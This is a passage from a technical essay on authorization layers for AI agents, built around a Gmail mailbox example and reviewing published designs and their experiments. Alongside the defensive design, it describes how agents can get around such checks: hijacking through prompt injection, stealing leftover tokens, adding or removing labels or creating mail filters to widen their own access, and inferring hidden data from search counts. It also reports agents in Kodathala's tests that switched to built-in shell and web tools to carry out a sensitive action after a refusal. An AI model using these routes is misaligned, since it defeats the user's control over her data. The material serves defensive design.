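PAuth requires each service to use a language model to translate tasks, and all the services must exchange signed envelopes in the same format. Sharma and colleagues measured an average translation cost of $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each service pays this separately. They built PAuth as an add-on for MCP servers that needs no changes to the agent or existing tools. A service that doesn't install it runs the agent's calls without this check.

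The services also receive more information about the user. Chase, for example, sees her Citi balance as well as the payment. In the version that Sharma and colleagues built, software between the agent and the services sends the text of each task to every connected server, so a calendar service could receive an instruction about a bank transfer. They consider some disclosure unavoidable because a service can't check a call against a task it hasn't received.

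If a website doesn't adopt PAuth, an organisation could run a trusted proxy that holds the OAuth tokens, checks each call and forwards the approved ones. The website would need no changes, but the user's protection would depend on the proxy.

### Does task authorization replace general rules?

Sharma and colleagues distinguish authorization for a task from general access control, and argue that a system can use both. In their example, a company caps an agent's payments at $500, but if a user tells the agent to pay $100, it isn't authorized to pay $499 even though that is under the cap. They classify Progent, a language for writing rules about agents' tool calls, as access control.

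The mailbox offers a test of this distinction. The table compares an idealised task check with the user's standing rules, leaving aside the difficulty with loops:

| Task the user types | Call the assistant makes | Check against the task | Her standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarize my unread mail" | Open an unread thread labelled Legal | Allow | Block |
| "Summarize my unread mail" | Send the summary to a colleague | Ask | Allow |
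| "Send 'Received, thanks' to Dana", with Dana's outside address | Send exactly that message | Allow | Ask |

When the user asked for a summary of all her unread mail, she forgot about the exception for the Legal thread, so a check against the task would let the assistant open it. Her standing rules would let the assistant email the summary to a colleague, which she never requested. Each check catches a call that the other would let through, so she is better off with both.

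The message to Dana is a harder case because the user has just typed the recipient and the exact words, yet her standing rule would require her to confirm them again. If the stricter outcome always applies, she loses some of the convenience that PAuth offers. If the signed task counts as her confirmation, she avoids the extra prompt, but the software that applies her rules needs access to the task and a way to verify her signature. Software can also write a new set of rules for each task, which makes the boundary between the two jobs less clear.

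## Where does a rules layer sit, and what does it do with each call?

Gmail can't store or apply the standing rules in the running example, so other software, called the rules layer, has to check the assistant's calls before they reach Gmail. The rules layer can run in several places, and where it runs affects which facts it can use and whether a hijacked assistant can get around it.

### One call, step by step

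Suppose the user asks what a supplier has agreed to, and the model decides to open a thread that carries both labels, Projects and Legal. The call goes through these steps:

1. The model proposes a call to get_thread with the thread's identifier. The assistant's program sends the call to the rules layer instead of to Gmail.
2. The layer identifies the user and the agent from the credentials on the connection.
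3. The layer reads the tool's name and its arguments.
4. The arguments contain an identifier but no labels, so the layer requests the thread's labels from Gmail.
5. The layer compares these facts with the rules. The rule against Legal mail matches.
6. The layer refuses the call and returns an error to the assistant. Gmail never receives the request for the text.
7. The layer logs the call, the decision and the reason for it.

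By the fifth step, the layer has gathered something like this:

```json
{
  "user": "maria@ourcompany.example",
  "agent": "mail-assistant",
  "tool": "get_thread",
  "arguments": { "thread_id": "t-4821" },
  "facts": { "labels": ["Projects", "Legal"] }
}
```

If the thread had only the label Projects, the layer would attach the access token and forward the call. It would hold a message to a client until the user confirmed it.

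The rules layer can't take the user's and agent's identities from the call's arguments, because the model writes those. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) warn in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that an agent able to choose its own identity could escape the rules meant for it.

The layer also has to handle failures. If Gmail doesn't return the thread's labels, the layer can't check whether the thread is off limits, so the safe course is to refuse the call. *Mandato* (2026), a design for a rule-checking proxy, puts this behaviour in a small component that intercepts calls, separate from the component that evaluates the rules. When a call needs confirmation, Mandato sets it aside so that the connection doesn't have to stay open until someone answers.

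Some calls also need a check on what they return. A search for "from:ariel marketing plan" mentions no label, but Gmail's results may include snippets of Legal threads, and a layer that only inspects the original arguments would let them through. The layer could add "label:Projects -label:Legal" to the search, or remove the forbidden threads from the results before the model receives them.

### A call must pass both checks

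A call runs only if both the rules and the scope permit it, because Gmail still checks the token when the rules layer forwards a call. If the user mistakenly writes a rule that allows permanent deletion, the layer forwards the call, but Gmail refuses it because gmail.modify doesn't cover that action.

If *S* is the set of calls that the scopes permit and *R* is the set that the rules let through, including calls the user has confirmed, then only calls in *S* ∩ *R* can run. The intersection is never larger than *S*, so no rule can widen the grant. Millstone and colleagues state that the same relation holds for whole exchanges (a call and the data that comes back), provided every exchange passes through the layer.

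Adding an allow rule can still give the assistant more access than it had before. If the user allows mail labelled Clients, the assistant can open threads it couldn't open before, even though the gmail.modify scope already permitted this. To control this, Millstone and colleagues have the party responsible for the data write a policy that sets the maximum access, while a second author writes a policy for each agent that can only narrow it. For example, a company could forbid its assistants to email outsiders, and an employee's rule to ask before sending outside messages would not override that.

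A token's scope adds less protection beyond the rules when several agents share the token. Suppose the layer uses the same gmail.modify token for the mail assistant and for a program that only needs to read newsletters. Gmail would let either one send mail, so only the rules prevent the newsletter program from doing so. If that program had its own read-only token, Gmail would also refuse the call.

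### Four places for the check

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, review 89 sources and describe a trade-off. A check close to the model knows more about the task but is easier to bypass, while a check close to the data is harder to bypass but knows less about why the agent made the call. For a mailbox, the main choices are these:

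| Place | Who holds the Gmail token | What the check can see | If an attacker controls the agent program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program | Usually the agent program | The conversation, earlier steps, calls and results | The attacker can skip the check and use the token |
| MCP proxy on the user's computer | The proxy, if it makes the calls to Gmail | MCP calls and their results | The attacker may be able to read the proxy's files, including the token |
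| Gateway on a separate host | The gateway, if it forwards the calls | Calls sent to it, and results if it forwards calls | The attacker is limited to calls the rules permit, unless another route exists |
| The mail service | The agent program or a proxy | The request, the token and the mailbox | The rules still apply to every request |

A check inside the agent program is the easiest to build. *Fine-Grained Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, a developer's blog post, outlines one that sends every tool call through a single function. The function checks whether the user may use the tool, then whether the arguments are acceptable, and runs the tool only if both checks pass. A check placed there can also use the task's history. For example, rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) can depend on which model call produced a message and which approvals came before an action.

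A rules layer works only if no code bypasses it by calling a tool directly. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) includes a program that scans an agent's source code for direct calls, but it misses calls that the software selects at run time and calls inside third-party libraries.

Prompt injection changes which calls the model proposes, but ordinary code can still check those calls, even in the same program. But if the attacker can run code there, perhaps through a tool that executes shell commands, he may be able to change the rules or copy the token. Kodathala (2026) therefore argues in *aiAuthZ* that the decision about each call belongs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials.

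An MCP proxy is a separate program that the agent treats as its tool server. The proxy passes permitted calls to the real server, so neither the agent nor the server needs changes. It receives the tool name, the arguments and the result, but not the user's original sentence unless the agent's software sends it along. Running the proxy on the user's computer gives limited protection. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that local MCP servers run with the same privileges as the client unless something restricts them. An agent that can read the user's files might therefore also read the proxy's files.

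A gateway on a separate host protects the rules and the token from an attacker who controls the agent's machine. The attacker can still submit calls, and the gateway will run any that the rules allow. The separate host adds a network trip to each call, and the assistant can't use the mailbox when the gateway is down.

A check at the service is the hardest to bypass, because every request for mail has to go there. Gmail could look up a thread's labels directly and apply the rule to any program with a token, but it often couldn't tell which task led to the call. Google doesn't offer such rules, so the user has to choose among the other three places.

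Surapani and colleagues recommend layering these checks, with one near the model to remove irrelevant tools and later ones to check arguments and data. The mail assistant could hide tools it never needs, send the remaining calls through a gateway, and rely on Gmail to enforce the scope.

### Closing the other routes

A rules layer controls only the calls that reach it. Suppose a user connected the assistant directly to Gmail before adding a gateway that blocks Legal mail, and the old token is still in a file on her computer. If the assistant can read files and run commands, it can take the token and request a Legal thread directly from Gmail. Gmail accepts the request, and the gateway has no record of it.

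Even an agent that hasn't been hijacked may bypass the rules layer, since a model that receives a refusal may try another tool. Kodathala connected a gateway to two agent programs but left their own shell, file and web tools switched on. The models used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without going through the gateway.

Kodathala gives three remedies. The weakest is a program that inspects the agent's configuration and reports any built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. A stronger one puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest keeps the credentials on the gateway, so the agent can refer to a token by name but never receives it. The gateway adds the token only after approving the call.

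In *Mandato*, the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, which proves its identity with a certificate. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) does the same for cloud systems, which reject every credential except the broker's. This is practical for servers that a company runs itself. But Gmail accepts a valid bearer token from anyone who presents it, so a mailbox owner has to control where the token is kept.

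The assistant should have a token that works only at the rules layer, and the layer should have a separate token for Gmail. The existing rule that an MCP server may accept only tokens issued for it supports this separation. Model Context Protocol explains that clients with tokens for the underlying service could bypass the server's limits.

Some companies use a token vault, which stores credentials for an agent. *AI Identity* (2026) describes two versions. In one, the agent presents a reference and the vault makes the outside call. In the other, the vault gives the agent a short-lived token for that one call. The first version suits the mailbox better, because even a short-lived Gmail token would let the agent open any message until the token expired.

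*MCP Authorization Isn’t Enough For AI Agents*, from the identity-software company Curity, proposes a related design in which the vault checks a policy before the MCP server receives the powerful token. The policy might let the mail tool send only to recipients the company has already approved. Curity presents this as a solution but gives no test results.

Moving the token into the layer also requires revoking the tokens the agent already has, including refresh tokens. Even then, an assistant that can control a browser where the user is signed in to Gmail can, for example, open the Legal thread without an OAuth token. *Kairos* (2026) addresses such gaps by placing its monitor where data enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment. The monitor therefore covers every channel the isolation permits, rather than only the actions the agent declares in tool calls.

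The layer becomes a more valuable target when it holds everyone's tokens. An attacker who takes over the gateway itself can use them all, and Kodathala's design doesn't protect against that.

### aiAuthZ: a gateway on a separate host

Kodathala's aiAuthZ is an open-source gateway that runs outside the agent's machine. It checks who sent the latest instruction, then whether that person may make the call. For the first check, the user's software uses a secret key to sign each message together with a single-use number and the time. The gateway accepts the signature for five minutes by default, and every tool call has to refer to the latest verified message. Someone else in a shared chat therefore can't gain the owner's permissions by claiming to be the owner.

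The second check uses the person's role, the arguments and limits on how often a tool may run. Rules can restrict file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the amount of data written. A recipient rule could keep the assistant's mail inside the company. But the published checks don't look up a thread's labels, so the Legal rule would need additional code. The gateway also returns only allow or deny, with no ask outcome.

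By default, aiAuthZ returns its decision to the agent's software, and something else has to run the approved call. An optional setting makes the gateway forward calls itself. The mailbox needs a gateway that holds the token, and aiAuthZ provides this only when that setting is on and the credentials are stored on the gateway.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attacks based on incidents from a study of live agents. Each model faced each attack five times, and a single dangerous call counted as a failure. Among the 14 models that completed all eight attacks, the share of attacks refused ranged from 38% to 100%. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. The test setup guaranteed this result, because the rules reserved the dangerous tools for the owner and the test treated the attacker as someone else. The result shows that the rules worked the same way whichever model proposed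 the call.

The banking tasks from AgentDojo are closer to the mail assistant's situation, because the malicious text arrives while the agent is working for its real user. The gateway used a list of known payees to block seven calls that served the attacker. Signing the user's messages didn't help, because the attacker's instructions ran with the user's permissions. Kodathala notes that any rules layer with the same list would have blocked the same calls.

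Without the gateway, no attack succeeded against either of the two models tested on these tasks, so there was little room for improvement. The gateway blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks and attacks for each model and condition.

Evaluating the rules locally took at most 0.03 milliseconds, compared with 1.1 to 12.5 seconds for a call to the language model. A gateway elsewhere on the network would take longer to reach, and a rule about labels would add a request to Gmail. The total delay should still be small compared with the model's, but Kodathala didn't measure it.

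The experiments also don't show how much the separate host contributes, because Kodathala didn't compare aiAuthZ with a check inside the agent program that used the same rules. The argument for moving the check there is based on who can change the rules and reach the token, and on the bypass through built-in tools.

aiAuthZ doesn't stop a harmful sequence of calls if the rules allow each one. In the mailbox, an assistant could read a Projects thread and then send its contents to a colleague who shouldn't have them. If the rules permit both calls, the gateway has no reason to object.

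### A boundary that also filters results

Millstone and colleagues built Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), a system that checks both the calls sent to a service and the results that come back. The service credential stays behind the boundary, and a component for each service translates calls and results into terms the rules can use, such as a record, its project and its fields. OBPE can permit, deny or hold a call. It can also narrow a search, drop records from the results, remove fields or mask text such as passwords.

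The authors work at Redpanda, which runs a commercial version, but their experiments use a simpler prototype that they released. They tested four models on 71 tasks with simulated copies of Jira (an issue tracker) and ServiceNow (a system for managing support requests). They ran 3,621 trials across all comparisons. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect.

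The main comparison gave every agent the same six written rules about handling data and added OBPE for half of them:

| Outcome | Written rules only | Written rules and OBPE |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Forbidden change took effect | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent completed the requested task | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent completed permitted work without a leak or forbidden change | 22.0% | 58.9% |

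A language model judged whether the agent completed each task. When Millstone and colleagues gave each family of similar tasks equal weight, OBPE reduced the failure rate by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9.

The written rules mainly changed what the agents put in their answers. They cut exact disclosures from 27.5% to 3.7%, but protected data still reached the model about as often as it did without them. Having a second model review the answers didn't prevent this either, because the review came after the data had arrived and any changes had taken effect. These results support checking the exchange between agent and tool, wherever the software runs.

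The lower completion rate partly reflects the choice of tasks. OBPE was supposed to deny ten of them and hold two, even though the judge still counted the requested actions toward completion. Only five tasks were supposed to pass through unchanged, too few to estimate how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

Millstone and colleagues don't report how much delay OBPE adds. It doesn't need another call to a language model, but it must process each request and response.

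The prototype also has no way to run a call after someone approves it. When an ask rule applies, it holds the call and sends nothing to the service. Millstone and colleagues say the commercial version can run approved calls, but they didn't test it in the study. They also didn't test live services or connections through the Model Context Protocol.

Filtering didn't prevent agents from working out some protected facts. In four trials, an agent reconstructed a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. Another agent searched repeatedly on a hidden field and used the number of results to narrow down its contents. Similarly, if the layer hid Legal threads but still reported how many matched a search, a mail assistant could search for a client's name and the word "lawsuit" and learn from the count that such a thread exists.

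## How does a rule test a label, a folder or a recipient?

The rules layer can test a condition only if it has the fact the condition depends on. A recipient's address is usually in the call, but the layer has to fetch a message's labels from Gmail, and they can change before the call runs. Searches are harder to check than single messages because one call covers many messages.

### Where the facts come from

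| The condition tests | Examples | Where the layer finds the fact |
|---|---|---|
| An argument of the call | Recipient, amount | In the call |
| An attribute of the object | Label, folder, owner | At the service that holds the object |
| The circumstances | Time of day, number of earlier calls | On a clock or in the layer's own log |

A rule can rely on a recipient's address even though the model writes it, because the service acts on the same value. If a hijacked assistant changes the address, the rule tests the new one. But a rule can't rely on an argument that only describes the object. For example, if a tool accepted both a thread's identifier and its label, the model could write "Projects" beside the identifier of a Legal thread.

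A rule that limits the number of calls can fail when two calls arrive together. Suppose the user limits her assistant to 20 messages an hour and it has sent 19. If two more calls are both checked while the log shows 19, both messages go out, for a total of 21. Millstone and colleagues therefore require the layer to decide calls that share a counter one at a time, using a log that can't change during the decision. They designed a rule that counts calls this way, but their released prototype doesn't run it.

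### Why a message's identifier is not enough

Every Gmail message has a permanent identifier. Google's *REST Resource* page for messages lists the labels in a separate field, so adding or removing a label doesn't change the identifier.

Looking up a message's labels takes little data, because Google returns only the message's identifier and labels if the layer requests the "minimal" format. Each label is also returned as an identifier, so a rule should store label identifiers rather than the names "Projects" and "Legal", which the user can change.

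Threads complicate testing for a label, because Gmail attaches labels only to messages. According to Google, a thread has a label if any of its messages has it. Labelling a thread labels the messages already in it, but not ones that arrive later.

Suppose the user labels a thread Projects and Legal. The company's lawyer then replies, and a filter that looks for the project's name gives the reply only the Projects label. A rule that tested only the reply's own labels would let the assistant read it, including the earlier messages it quotes in full.

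It is safer to treat the whole thread as Legal if any message in it has that label. For Projects, the user can let the assistant read a thread when one message has the label or only when every message does. If one is enough, the assistant sees new replies immediately, including any that a stranger manages to add. If every message needs the label, the assistant misses new replies until the user or a filter labels them. The pseudocode below requires only one labelled message, since the user wants help with current project mail.

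### Reading a message or a thread

The pseudocode is for a layer that holds the token and calls the Gmail API directly. PROJECTS and LEGAL stand for the two labels' IDs.

```
function readable(thread):
    labels = every label on every message in thread
    return PROJECTS in labels and LEGAL not in labels

function read_message(message_id):
    message = gmail.messages.get(message_id, format = "full")
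    thread  = gmail.threads.get(message.threadId, format = "minimal")
    if readable(thread): return message
    return BLOCKED

function read_thread(thread_id):
    thread = gmail.threads.get(thread_id, format = "full")
    if readable(thread): return thread
    return BLOCKED
```

Here the layer fetches the text before it decides, and passes it to the model only if the thread is readable. It could instead check the labels first and never fetch the text of a Legal message, as in the earlier step-by-step example. That keeps confidential text out of the layer, but the labels can change in the short gap between the check and the fetch.

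A request for a thread has no way to leave out some of its messages. Google lists parameters for the format and the headers, but none for labels. If the user wanted the assistant to read the permitted part of a mixed thread, the layer would have to remove the other messages itself. This is how the two approaches treat one thread:

| Message | Labels | Filter message by message | Test the whole thread |
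|---|---|---|---|
| Ariel's plan | Projects | Show | Block |
| The lawyer's comments | Projects, Legal | Remove | Block |
| Ariel's answer, which quotes the lawyer | Projects | Show | Block |
| A supplier's reply | None | Remove | Block |

Filtering each message separately keeps Ariel's plan but also lets through the lawyer's comments where an allowed message quotes them. The thread can also leak text, because Google's *REST Resource* page for threads lists a snippet field, which could contain text from a removed message. A layer that filters messages should delete that snippet or rebuild it from the remaining messages.

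### Searching the mailbox

A search can return many objects, and the layer can restrict the search before Gmail runs it or filter the results afterward. Google's *Method* page for messages.list describes two parameters for restricting the search. *q* takes the same search text as the Gmail search box. *labelIds* returns only messages that carry all the labels in a list, and there is no equivalent parameter for excluding a label.

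```
function search(query, page):
    result = gmail.messages.list(q = query,
                                 labelIds = [PROJECTS],
                                 pageToken = page)
    kept = []
    for hit in result.messages:
        thread = gmail.threads.get(hit.threadId, format = "minimal")
        if readable(thread): add hit to kept
    return kept, result.nextPageToken
```

This function limits the search request to messages with the Projects label, then drops hits from threads that also carry the Legal label. Each hit contains only a message ID and a thread ID, so the layer has to look up every thread to check its labels. A page of results holds 100 messages by default and 500 at most.

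Gmail applies *labelIds* to individual messages, so requiring the label in the request makes the search miss a new reply that nobody has labelled, even though read_message would open it. The layer could leave *labelIds* out and rely on the second step, but it would then have to look up threads from across the mailbox.

### Changing the query or filtering the results

The layer could also add "-label:Legal" to the request's search text to exclude Legal mail. That would remove many of the lookups, but it would mix the layer's own condition with text that the model wrote.

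Suppose the model searches for "invoice OR contract" and the layer adds "-label:Legal" at the end. If the service applies the exclusion only to "contract", Legal mail that mentions an invoice still comes back. Putting the model's words in parentheses fixes the ordinary case, but the layer also has to handle a closing parenthesis in the query, which could end the group early. The *labelIds* parameter avoids this because it is separate from the search text.

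Millstone and colleagues require the combined query to return only what both conditions permit. If the layer can't guarantee this for a service's query language, it must refuse the search. In 116 trials of the main comparison in their experiment, the simulated service mishandled the combined query, and in 65 of those the search became broader than it should have been. Leaving out all 116 trials changed the measured reduction in failures by less than one percentage point.

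A search by label through the API also checks each message separately, while Gmail's own interface can search across a whole thread, according to Google's *Searching for Messages*. With "-label:Legal" alone, Tuesday's reply from the lawyer would appear in the results, because the reply itself has no Legal label. The interface also recognises a user's alternative addresses when she searches by sender, but the API doesn't. A user who tests a rule in Gmail's search box may therefore see different results from the ones her assistant gets.

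| | Change the query | Filter the results |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden mail reaches the layer | No, if the query works as intended | Yes, or at least its identifiers |
| Extra requests | None | Up to one for each result |
| What can break | The combined query may mean something else | Pages come back short or empty |
| What can leak | The search may test text that the model isn't allowed to see | Counts and page tokens may reflect hidden mail |

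The search function above leaves out Gmail's estimate of the total number of results because counts can reveal the existence of hidden threads. An empty page with a token for the next page also hints at them, so a more careful version would keep fetching until it had filled a page or run out of results.

Changing the query doesn't prevent the leak in which Millstone and colleagues' agent searched on a hidden field. In a mailbox, an assistant that may see only subject lines but can search message text could learn what a message says by testing one word at a time. Google prevents this for applications that hold only gmail.metadata, the scope for headers and labels, by forbidding the *q* search parameter. An assistant with gmail.modify can use *q*, so a layer that hides message text would also have to limit searches.

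Filtering can also mislead the model. If the only reply from a supplier is in a Legal thread, the assistant may tell the user that the supplier never answered. Millstone and colleagues note that a warning may reveal that protected data exists. The layer could attach the same notice to every search, such as "This search covers only project mail". This would disclose the rule but not whether a particular search had hidden anything.

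Filtering depends on knowing where the labels are in a response. This is easy with the Gmail API because it documents every field, but a layer in front of an arbitrary MCP server may have to infer their location. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers declared the structure of their output. For the other tools, someone has to describe the output structure and update the description when the server changes.

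Even a perfect label filter controls only which messages the assistant gets, and a permitted message can contain a password. Millstone and colleagues tested one model while adding controls in stages. With controls on whole records only, 46.7% of trials avoided all three failures they measured. Removing sensitive fields raised this to 69.4%. Masking other fields and limiting which ones the agent could change raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns such as credentials inside text raised it to 100%. They chose tasks with many secrets inside permitted records, so an ordinary mailbox might need the later controls less often.

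### Sending to a list with one outside address

In the Gmail API, the call contains a message's recipients in encoded form. Google's *Create and send email messages* explains that the application writes the whole message in the standard email format, encodes it as a single string and puts it in a field named "raw". The layer has to decode that string to find the addresses.

```
function send_message(raw):
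    mail = parse_email(base64url_decode(raw))
    recipients = every address in mail.To, mail.Cc and mail.Bcc
    if recipients is empty: return BLOCKED

    outside = each recipient whose domain is not "ourcompany.example"
    if outside is empty: return gmail.messages.send(raw)
    return ASK(outside)
```

A rule about recipients has to test every one of them, including those in the Bcc field. Suppose the assistant addresses a project update to nine colleagues and copies one supplier. The layer finds the outside address and holds the message. A rule worded as "allow if a recipient works here" would let the message through, because nine of the ten recipients do.

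The layer must also match the exact domain. A check for addresses ending in "ourcompany.example" would accept one at "notourcompany.example". The layer should ignore the display name beside an address, since anyone can write "dana@ourcompany.example" there.

The problem with identifiers also applies to company mailing lists. The address project-team@ourcompany.example is inside the company, but if the company allows outsiders on its lists, one of the members may be the supplier. The address doesn't show this, so the layer would have to look up the members in the company's directory. If it can't, it could ask the user before any message to a list, though some of those prompts would be unnecessary.

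The call may also leave out the recipients. Google's *Method* page for drafts.send describes a call that sends an existing draft to the addresses in the draft's own headers. The layer has to fetch the draft to check those addresses, and another call could change the draft before it goes out. To ensure that it sends the version it checked, the layer could fetch the full message, check it, and send that copy with messages.send. The original would remain in the drafts folder unless the layer deleted it.

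Removing the supplier's address and sending the message to the nine colleagues without asking the user would change what she is doing, and she might believe that the supplier had received the update. Narrowing a search this way is mostly harmless. Millstone and colleagues let their system drop a field from a change only if the service's description marks this as safe. Otherwise, the system must refuse the call.

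### AC4A: writing the permission once

The same label rule appears in three of the functions above, and a new tool for reading mail would need a fourth copy. In *AC4A* (Access Control for Agents), Sharma and Grossman (2026) propose attaching permissions to resources instead, so that one permission covers every tool that reaches the resource. They also apply the same permissions to agents that operate web pages.

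The developer of an application first arranges its resources in a tree. In a calendar, a year contains months and a month contains days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action:

```
Year(2026)::Month(June), read
```

A permission can let an agent read every event in June 2026. Permission for a year covers all its months. A question mark stands for any value, so Year(?)::Month(January) means January of every year. Reading and creating are separate actions, so permission to read events doesn't include permission to create them.

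When the agent calls a tool, a "permission function" written by the developer translates the call and its arguments into the permissions it needs. AC4A then works out what is missing. In outline, it does this for each action:

```
remaining = everything the call needs
for each permission the user has granted for this action:
    remaining = resource_difference(remaining, permission)
allow the call only if remaining is empty
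```

The developer also writes resource_difference, which subtracts one granted permission from what the call still needs. Suppose an agent tries to read events from 15 June to 10 July 2026, and the developer's function works in whole months, so the call needs permission for June and July. The user has granted only June, so July remains and AC4A refuses the call. Its dashboard shows her the missing permission so she can see what to add.

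The function is allowed to subtract too little. If an agent needs three tags and has permission for one, the function can return the other two or all three. Returning all three may block a call that the user has permitted, but it can't let through one that she hasn't. Sharma and Grossman also ask developers to make sure the result doesn't depend on the order in which AC4A goes through the permissions.

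On a web page, the agent sees elements such as buttons and tables instead of making tool calls. A configuration file links these elements to resources and actions. For Outlook's web calendar, the file links the calendar grid to the year and month read from a button on the page. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A puts a dark box over any element the agent has no permission for. It checks again whenever the page or the permissions change.

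An element that the file doesn't mention stays visible. Sharma and Grossman consider this practical because most of a page is headings, logos and navigation. But if Microsoft redesigns the page, an outdated file may leave private events visible. For tool calls, a developer can instead require broad permission for any call that the mapping doesn't include.

The evaluation of AC4A consists of two demonstrations. In the first, an agent plays tic-tac-toe and needs separate permissions to read and to delete the records of past games. In the second, an agent checks a calendar and books a flight. With permission to read June 2026, it could see June but not July, and it couldn't add an event on 29 June. It could book a particular flight only after the user granted permission to create that booking, and it couldn't read the user's credit card details without another permission. AC4A applied the same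 limits to tool calls and web pages.

Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests on purpose. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works in these applications, but the paper has no figures for how often it would block legitimate work, how much delay it adds or how often developers make mistakes in the mappings. Such mistakes matter a great deal because AC4A relies entirely on the mapping. If the permission function returns only January for a call that also reads half of February, AC4A won't detect the error.

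AC4A also handles the Gmail example awkwardly, because its permissions can only add access. The result for a thread labelled both Projects and Legal therefore depends on the mapping. If permission for either label is enough, permission for Projects gives access to the thread. If the call needs permission for every label on the thread, the missing permission for Legal blocks it, as the user wants. But a thread labelled Projects and Clients would then need permission for Clients too, and granting that would also give access to client mail unrelated to her projects. A developer would have to build the exception for Legal into the mapping.

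AC4A can't test whether an amount is below a limit such as $200, so a developer would have to define "checkout" and "checkout under $200" as separate resources. Sharma and Grossman plan to add comparisons.

### When the agent can change the label

Label rules have the same weakness as a label picker, because an assistant that can apply the Projects label can extend its own access. It could also remove the Legal label from one of the 12 threads that carry both. According to Google's documentation, the gmail.modify scope lets an application add up to 100 labels to a message and remove up to 100 in a single call.

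The layer therefore needs a rule that blocks calls to add the Projects label or remove the Legal label, since either change gives the assistant access to more mail. Removing Projects or adding Legal only reduces its access, although a hijacked assistant could do this to hide messages from itself and leave the user with an incomplete answer.

The rule has to cover every method that changes labels, including those that work on whole threads or on many messages at once. It also has to protect the label itself. Google's *gmail v1.users.labels*, a reference for programmers, says that users can modify and delete the labels they create. If someone deletes Projects, the assistant loses access to everything and the user will soon notice, but deleting Legal makes the 12 threads readable with no visible sign of a problem.

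Company accounts also have classification labels, which are separate from the ordinary labels in the inbox. Testing classification labels instead wouldn't solve the problem, because the methods that change a message's ordinary labels can change its classification too.

### When the answer changes after the check

Suppose the layer looks up a thread's labels and finds only Projects. If the user then adds the Legal label before the layer fetches the text from Gmail, the assistant receives a thread that is now off limits, even though the check was correct when it ran.

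The functions above avoid this by fetching the text first. In read_thread, the labels and the text come back in the same response, so they reflect the same moment. In read_message, the layer checks the labels after it fetches the text, so it catches a Legal label that the user added between the fetch and the check. No check helps if she adds the label after the assistant has read the message, because the model already has the text.

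Saving earlier lookups makes the gap longer. A layer that keeps each thread's labels for an hour makes fewer requests, but it may keep allowing a thread for up to an hour after the user labels it Legal. Each Gmail message also carries the identifier of its last change, which the layer can compare with the one it saved. This mainly helps to detect changes, since the layer still has to request the current identifier from Gmail. The gap is longest for calls that wait for the user's confirmation, so the layer should look up the facts again before running them.

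### Folders, shortcuts and copies

A file's identifier usually stays the same when someone moves it, so testing a rule for the folder Projects requires looking up where the file is now. It also requires checking the folders above that one, because the file may be in a subfolder. If the assistant can move files, it can give itself access to one by moving it, just as it could by changing a label. Moving a folder is worse, since everything inside moves too.

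A shortcut is a small file that points to another file. If a shortcut in Projects leads to a contract in Legal, the layer has to follow it and test the contract's location. Testing the shortcut's location would let the assistant open the contract. AC4A represents a file path as a chain of directories, so a developer should also resolve links and ".." steps before translating the path. Otherwise "/projects/../legal/contract.txt" might look like a file under projects.

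Copies are harder because they have no link to the original and don't inherit its label. If a colleague forwards a Legal message under a new subject, the new thread has no Legal label. If she also adds the project's name and a filter labels the thread Projects, the assistant can read it.

Gmail doesn't allow labels on drafts. If the user starts a reply to her lawyer, the draft can't have the Legal label, even though the other messages in the thread do. The whole-thread test blocks the draft because of those messages' labels. A rule that checked only the draft's own labels wouldn't block it.

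Information can also appear in several places without anyone copying it. In Sharma and Grossman's example, an agent with permission to see only this week's calendar can read that a meeting is weekly and infer that it will take place next week. Some systems address part of this problem by following data as it moves through an agent, but a rule that tests one call at a time does not.

### Objects that no rule has seen

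A rule that lists particular files doesn't cover a file that the assistant creates later. If the layer blocks everything that matches no rule, the assistant may be unable to reopen its own notes. If the layer allows files that match no rule, the assistant could copy text from a restricted file into a new, unrestricted one. A folder rule works better, as long as the layer makes the assistant create its files in a folder that already has suitable rules.

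Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, study a more serious version, in which the new object gives the agent new powers. Their examples are mostly credentials, accounts and rented computers. Suppose a user lets her agent spend up to $20 on one computer that can only read data. The agent pays a price within the limit and the provider delivers a computer, but it comes with an administrator's credential. Every check on the purchase passes, because the problem is in what the provider delivered.

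Zhu and Wang separate permission to request a resource from permission to use it. When the provider returns a resource, a trusted broker holds it where the agent can't reach it. The broker reads the provider's records to find out what the resource can actually do, then decides whether the agent may use it. If the records are missing or unclear, the resource stays locked. The agent never receives the credential, only a reference that works through the broker.

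The broker tests each new resource together with everything the agent already has. For example, if the user allows one active helper program, an agent might register four under different names. A spending limit wouldn't catch this if the helpers are free. A refund doesn't necessarily end the agent's access, since the agent may get the money back and still hold a working credential.

In tests on five kinds of resource, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another 18 cases with Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, both harmless cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized start. Zhu and Wang defined these cases in advance, so the results show that the software follows its specification. The tests didn't measure how often real agents acquire excessive powers, or test whether providers' records are complete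 enough for the broker to make its judgments.

The closest equivalent in a mailbox is a filter. An assistant that also held Google's scope for mail settings could create a filter that adds the Projects label to every incoming message. A rule about reading or sending wouldn't match the call that creates the filter, because that call does neither. Gmail would then add the label that gives the assistant access to each new message, so the rule against relabelling would have no call to block.

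## How do allow, ask and block rules combine, and what follows a block?

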